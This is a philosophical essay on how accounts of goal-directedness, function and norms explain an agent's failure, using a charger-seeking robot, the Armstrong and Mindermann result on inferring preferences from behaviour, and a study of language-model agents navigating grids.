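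The objection concerned theories in the tradition of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). On these theories, goal-directed behaviour is plastic, meaning it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning it compensates for disturbances along the way. A heat-seeking missile qualifies because it turns when its target turns. These theories allow for errors, and Duke University's *Teleology* even argues that persistence requires occasional errors, since it is the ability to recover from them. But recovering means getting back on course for the goal, and we can recognise that only if we have seen similar systems reach it.

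Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, considers a repair that defines the cat's goal by what it would do. If a mouse came out, the cat would chase and catch it. This definition fails if the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, because the cat would then forget the mouse, although it is waiting for one now. Even if we stipulate that the cat's state of mind stays the same, a door might slam in its face. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and "the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it" is trivial, because the same is true of a sleeping dog.

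The repair also produces too many goals. The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there for cream. In Douglas Ehring's example, which Tugby discusses, a bird of prey tries to kill but only ever wounds. Its actual and hypothetical behavior both suggest that wounding is its goal.

Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that we can't reduce to patterns of behaviour. Some philosophers think of fragility this way, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view, a system can have a goal without reaching it. However, the view takes directedness as basic, whereas someone who wants to ground norms has to explain it. It also doesn't explain what is bad about missing a goal. A fragile glass that never breaks hasn't failed at anything, so we would still need to know why a cat that never catches a mouse has failed.

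### Six ways to miss a charger

Suppose a cleaning robot has to get back to its charger before its battery runs out. It can fail in at least six ways.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Bad luck | The robot correctly estimates that the corridor is clear nine days in ten, but today there is a suitcase in the way. |
| False model | The robot's map shows the charger in the kitchen, but someone has moved it to the hall. |
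| Faulty execution | The robot chooses the right route but turns too far at the last corner and stops beside the charger. |
| Impossible goal | Someone has locked the charger in a cupboard. |
| Chronic failure | The robot has missed the charger nine times in ten since its first day. |
| Damage | The robot used to dock reliably, but a fall has bent its axle. |

The cases can overlap, since a false map or a bad motor could cause chronic failure. Chronic failure gets its own row because there is no good record from which to infer what the robot was trying to do. Predictable lapses, such as Professor Procrastinate's, are a kind of faulty execution that the agent can plan around.

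*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives three reasons why an agent that intends to reach some state may depart from the best policy for reaching it. Its training may have stopped too early, its model of the environment may be wrong, or it may be balancing several goals. Balancing goals needn't be a failure. A robot that stops on its way to the charger to mop up a spill, and then runs out of power, may have made a reasonable choice, but an observer who knows only about its goal of reaching the charger will call it a mistake.

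An agent can also miss its goal without being at fault. The robot that meets the suitcase misses its goal, but there is nothing it should have done differently. An account of norms therefore needs one standard for outcomes and another for the agent's actions.

### Regulators and failure rates

In Virgo and colleagues' framework, an agent succeeds only if it and its environment stay in the good set forever, and it fails as soon as they leave. If the two-state thermostat starts switched on at 21 °C, the room briefly reaches 22 °C before the thermostat turns off. The thermostat then keeps the room between 19 and 21 °C forever, but the framework still counts it as failing to regulate from that starting state, and doesn't distinguish this failure from a more serious one, such as letting the pipes freeze.

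Virgo and colleagues can still call this thermostat a good regulator, because it would never leave the good set if it started from certain other states. The term describes what a system can do from a suitable start, not how well it is doing now. The framework also does not include bad luck, because its systems are deterministic, so the suitcase in the corridor would be part of an unsuitable starting state.

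The account handles agents with false models better, because an observer can attribute to an agent beliefs about an environment other than the real one. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, so that the room cools when the thermostat is on. It starts on at 19 °C, the room drops to 18 °C, and the cold reading keeps it on. An observer can still interpret the thermostat as if it were in a heated room. On that interpretation, it is a perfect regulator according to its own model. It believed that the room was at 19 or 20 °C and would warm up, so its model ruled out a cold reading.

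But an observer can excuse almost any failure by attributing a false belief to the agent, as with McGregor and colleagues' as-if agents. The corroded thermostat would perfectly regulate a room that stayed at 20 °C by itself, so the observer can interpret its damage as a false belief about the room.

Richens and colleagues use a failure rate that varies by degree, comparing an agent's chance of success with the best achievable chance. If no route is better than the corridor, a robot that takes it has a failure rate of zero, even on the day of the suitcase. A robot that docks 10% of the time when the best policy would dock 90% of the time has a failure rate of about 0.89. If even the best policy would dock only 10% of the time, the same robot has a failure rate of zero. Unlike the good set, this measure distinguishes incompetence from bad luck and from the difficulty of the task.

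By this standard, a robot whose charger is in a locked cupboard isn't falling short either, because no policy would give it any chance of docking. Damage is harder to classify. If we count the bent axle as part of the robot, we should compare the robot with a sound one, which does much better. If we count the axle as part of the environment, the robot isn't falling short, because even the best policy couldn't get it to dock. An owner deciding whether to repair the robot needs the first comparison, and a programmer checking its software needs the second.

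### What the robot ought to have done

Finlay points out that "It ought to have rained today, but it didn't" makes sense, because a dry day doesn't change what was likely. Similarly, given its goal of docking, the robot ought to have taken the corridor, even though its battery died beside the suitcase. If the charger has moved to the hall, the robot ought to have gone to the hall relative to the facts, but to the kitchen relative to its map. A thermostat with a corroded contact ought to have switched the heater on, if we leave the corrosion out of the circumstances.

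So an "ought" can still be true when what ought to happen doesn't. That isn't enough to explain failure, though, because the rain didn't fail at anything by not falling. The robot, unlike the rain, has an end. But under Finlay's theory, we can judge the robot by any end we like. For example, perhaps it ought to have stayed where it was so that nobody would trip over it in the dark. Whether the robot has failed by its own standard depends on which end is its goal, and we need some other account to determine that.

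Impossible goals are a harder case. If the charger is in a locked cupboard, the probability of docking is zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability fails because it requires dividing by zero. The same problem arises for the prisoner who wants to reach Harlem. Finlay suggests giving up the formula, but that doesn't by itself provide an answer.

We can work out what the robot ought to do by leaving the lock out of the circumstances. Given that the charger is in the cupboard and that the robot docked, it almost certainly went to the cupboard, so that is where it ought to go. This is good advice for a robot that doesn't know about the lock. A robot that does know should probably save its battery and beep for help, but that advice serves a different goal.

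Some ends are impossible whichever facts we leave out. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it is logically impossible to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Finlay notes, however, that something can be possible as far as someone knows without being logically possible. A geometer in 1800 might reasonably have thought that one approach was more likely than another to feature in a solution, and in that sense ought to have tried it. Ordinary probability theory can't represent the geometer's judgment, because it gives every logical impossibility a probability of zero. The end-relational theory would need a theory of probability for people who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know.

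### The shopping list

If goals are predictions, all six robots falsely predicted that they would dock. But a forecaster also makes a false prediction when she says a storm will hit land and it turns out to sea, and we correct her forecast. The view that goals are predictions has to explain why, in the robots' case, the world should have been different rather than the prediction.

In the classic example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain exactly the same words. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his performance, and he can't correct it by changing the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

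The wording and the mismatch are the same in both cases, so neither can explain where the mistake lies. A predictive-processing theorist might answer that a goal is a prediction held so firmly that the world has to change to match it. This explains whether the prediction or the world will change, but not which should. Suppose the detective is too proud to correct the record and secretly swaps the man's margarine for butter. The record now works just like an optimistic prior, since the detective keeps it and acts to make it true. But the man still made no mistake by buying margarine.

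Perhaps the record has become a standard for the detective, and he would fail to meet it if the man noticed the swap. That seems right, and it suggests that a prediction can set a standard only for an agent whose actions it guides. We can describe this guidance without normative terms, just as we can describe how turning a thermostat's dial changes a room's temperature. But the fact that the record guided the detective doesn't settle whether he should have followed it or corrected it.

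Anscombe remarks that if someone went shopping in Oxford with shark-fishing tackle on the list and came home without any, nobody would call that a mistake in performance. Any mistake was in writing the list. Similarly, a robot whose charger is behind a locked cupboard door should give up the prediction that it will dock. But an optimistic prior works by resisting evidence of failure, so the robot may keep bumping into the cupboard until its battery dies. Holding the prediction firmly helps the robot get round a suitcase but is a fault here, so we can't use how firmly it holds the prediction to decide when it should give up.

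### Malfunction

Neither a wooden spoon nor a stopped heart can pump blood, but only the heart is malfunctioning. An account of functions therefore has to explain how a thing can keep a function it can't perform.

Selection accounts easily explain how something can fail at its function. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping helped its owner's ancestors, and that history doesn't change when the heart stops. Even if a disease stopped most of the world's hearts, their function would still be to pump.

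Self-maintenance accounts have more difficulty explaining failure. Nahas and Sachs write in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* that, on the organisational approach, any part of a system has a function if it helps maintain the whole. Taken literally, this implies that a heart loses its function when it stops, because it no longer helps maintain the body. A stopped heart therefore could not count as failing to perform its function.

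Barandiaran and Rama have a reply, because they base norms on what the other parts of a system presuppose rather than on what a part actually contributes. The liver still needs blood after the heart stops, and the failure appears as a breakdown in coordination between the two organs. This reply works as long as the patient is alive and the need is unmet. But suppose surgeons connect the patient to a heart-lung machine, which now supplies the liver with blood. Nothing in the body depends on the heart any more, but the surgeons still think the heart needs mending.

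A defender of the self-maintenance account could say that the patient on the machine is no longer maintaining himself, so the relevant system is his body as it was before. Alternatively, the defender could compare his heart with hearts in general. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, who defines functions by their contribution to a system's goals, holds that a diseased heart is defective because hearts typically pump. If a disease stopped most hearts, Boorse would compare them with hearts over a longer period. Either reply lets the defender say that the patient's heart is malfunctioning. But the standard then comes from the past or from other bodies, and self-maintenance was attractive because it drew the standard from how this body works now.

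The compression account can handle slight damage. Suppose a part-by-part description of a healthy heart takes 1,000 bits, and a description of it as a pump, plus any leftover details, takes 600. A torn valve might add 50 bits to the shorter description, but the hypothesis that the heart is for pumping would still save 350. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Petersen wants to be able to say that something was optimised for a task but isn't very good at it. Wentworth suggests not requiring the best possible design, since optimisation usually stops well short of that.

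Severe damage is a bigger problem for the account. If scarring adds 450 bits, describing the heart as a pump takes 1,050 bits, which is longer than the part-by-part description. The heart then no longer has the function of pumping, so on this account even the worst-damaged heart isn't malfunctioning. That is reasonable in extreme cases, since a heap of ash isn't a defective house, but it is hard to accept for a scarred heart, because the patient may be dying from its failure to pump.

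The best reply is probably to describe the whole body instead of just the heart. An organ with valves, connected to thousands of blood vessels, is much easier to describe if we assume it is for pumping, even when it is badly scarred. The heart can then be much more damaged and still have the function of pumping, but this approach requires another choice about which data to compress.

A commenter on the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues adds that functions hold only under certain conditions. A heart is supposed to pump within a narrow range of temperatures and oxygen levels, so one that stops in freezing water may not be defective. Any of the three accounts can then treat bad luck and impossible goals as cases in which every part works properly but the outcome is still bad. The commenter warns that the right conditions are hard to work out from first principles.

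### Nine misses in ten

Suppose the robot with the chronic problem has docked on 10 of its last 100 trips. One hypothesis is that it wants to reach the charger and succeeds 10% of the time. Another is that it wants to avoid the charger and succeeds 90% of the time. Both give each docking a probability of 0.1 and each miss a probability of 0.9, so both give the whole record the same probability,

0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰

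By Bayes' rule, the record of the robot's trips can't change the odds between its wanting the charger and its wanting to avoid it. If we thought the first was 50 times more likely at the start, we should still think so after a million trips.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about two physical theories with identical predictions. One may seem less likely at the start, but no data will change their relative probability. In physics this hardly matters in practice, because we can use either theory to make predictions. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the robot, because we should fix its steering if it wants to reach the charger, but take the charger away if it wants to avoid it.

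Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Suppose an observer knows the agent's whole policy π, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if

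p(R) = π

Every reward function is compatible with an agent's policy π, because the agent could have that reward function and a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. So even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour rules out no goals. Whatever an observer does on the agent's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the robot's behaviour may not lead us to conclude that it wants the charger and steers badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Applying *p* to *R* gives the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, which makes them nearly as simple as any pair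 that fits.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do anything except what it does, and always fails |

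A sensible account of a human being must describe both what the person wants and how they tend to go wrong, which takes more information than describing their behaviour alone. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the behaviour, 1,010 to give an absurd account of the person's wants and errors, and 1,200 to give the sensible one. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, the absurd account is 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable as the sensible one, judged by simplicity alone.

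Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed pair fits the policy exactly as well as the original. It is only slightly longer, because it needs just two minus signs. In the robot's case, the reversed pair is the hypothesis that it wants to avoid the charger and is bad at it.

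The argument about simplicity is partly informal. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is also made about humans, and it may not hold for simpler agents. A simple robot's goal and steering fault might together take no more bits to describe than its behaviour, in which case the absurd pairs would be only as simple as the sensible one.

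The reversed pair is the bigger problem, and it affects the compression account too. Choosing the design that is best at pumping is the same as choosing the one that is worst at not pumping. A short description in terms of pumping therefore shows that pumping matters to the design. To conclude that pumping is a success, we also have to assume that optimisers aim for more of their objective rather than less.

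### What would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann consider their result an instance of Hume's problem, with the reward function as the "ought" and behaviour as the "is". They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no amount of observation can supply. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

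A common one is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If we treat docking and missing as the robot's two options, the difference in value between them is

ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2

so the robot prefers to miss. The assumption gives a definite answer, but the wrong one if the robot has a steering fault. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, an agent that keeps making the same mistake misleads this method.

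We could instead assume that agents do better than chance at what they are trying to do. Nahas and Sachs describe the biologist Daniel McShea's measure of persistence, which compares how often a system moves towards a goal after a disturbance with how often it would do so by chance. If a robot moving at random would dock at its charger on 1% of its trips, a robot that docks on 10% seems to be aiming for the charger. This assumption works for many agents that steer badly, but not for a robot whose left and right motors are swapped.

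A related assumption is that agents fail more often at hard tasks than at easy ones. If a robot docks with its charger on 95% of trips when the floor is clear and on 10% when it is cluttered, it seems to want the charger. It could instead want to avoid the charger, but only if it is very bad at standing still, which is all that avoiding the charger would take. This assumption seems more trustworthy than noisy rationality because it uses the pattern of the failures and not just their number.

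In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more cluttered, which suggests that it had the goal but was limited in its ability to reach it. Other mistakes looked more like the effect of a competing goal. When a grid contained a key that had no use, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

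They also trained classifiers to read from the model's internal states where it represented itself and the goal, and found that its moves broadly fitted this rough map. This kind of evidence can distinguish a false map from faulty execution. If the robot drives to the kitchen and its internal map puts the charger there, its steering is fine. But calling the internal state a map of the charger's position assumes that the state is supposed to represent that position, and misrepresentation raises the same questions as failure.

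Arghal and colleagues mention conditions under which behaviour alone could identify an agent's goal. The agent would have to be fully observable, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, which the observer could design. These conditions avoid the problem of chronic failure by ruling out agents that chronically fail. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) has the more modest aim of finding out what an AI system might do given our uncertainty about its model of the world. That could be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy the system, but it doesn't determine which of the system's possible actions would be mistakes.

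We can also use a system's history to decide which goal it has. The robot's makers built it to dock, and the ancestors of Ehring's bird survived by killing their prey, so we can say what each is failing to do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it is about what we can infer from behaviour. Evolutionary history is a limited guide to people's goals, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, are certainly not the same as evolution's. Appealing to history seems the most natural answer for the robot and the bird, but it relies on where they came from rather than on anything they predict or that we can predict about them.

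### The accounts compared

The table assumes that the robot's goal is to dock, except in the case of chronic failure, which tests whether the account can establish that goal. The example for self-maintenance is an animal looking for food instead of the robot, because the robot's standards come from its users.

| Account | Bad luck | False model | Faulty execution | Impossible goal | Chronic failure | Damage |
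|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes reached | Goal missed, if similar systems succeed | Goal missed, if similar systems succeed | Goal missed, if similar systems succeed | No goal, if no such system ever succeeds | Goal in doubt | Goal known from earlier successes |
| Good set | Not regulating from that state | May regulate perfectly by its own model | Not regulating from that state | No regulating set | Observer supplies the goal | Can pass for a false model |
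| Failure rate | No shortfall | Shortfall | Shortfall, if execution is up to the agent | No shortfall | Observer supplies the goal | Depends on whether the damaged part belongs to the agent |
| End-relational "ought" | Did what it ought | Did what it ought relative to its map only | Didn't do what it ought | No answer from the usual formula | Speaker supplies the end | Didn't do what it ought, if the circumstances leave out the damage |
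| Goals as predictions | False prediction | False prediction | False prediction | False prediction that the agent should give up | Goal lasts only if the prediction resists evidence | False prediction that the agent can't make true |
| Selection history | Goal missed, no malfunction | False map | Part doesn't do what it is for | Goal missed, no malfunction | Ancestors or makers supply the goal | Malfunction |
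| Self-maintenance | Need unmet, no malfunction | Poor coordination | Poor coordination | Need unmet, no malfunction | The body's needs supply the goal | Malfunction while the body needs the part |
| Shortest description | Goal missed, no malfunction | Goal missed | Goal missed | Goal missed, no malfunction | Can't separate the goal from its opposite | Malfunction, unless the damage is too great |
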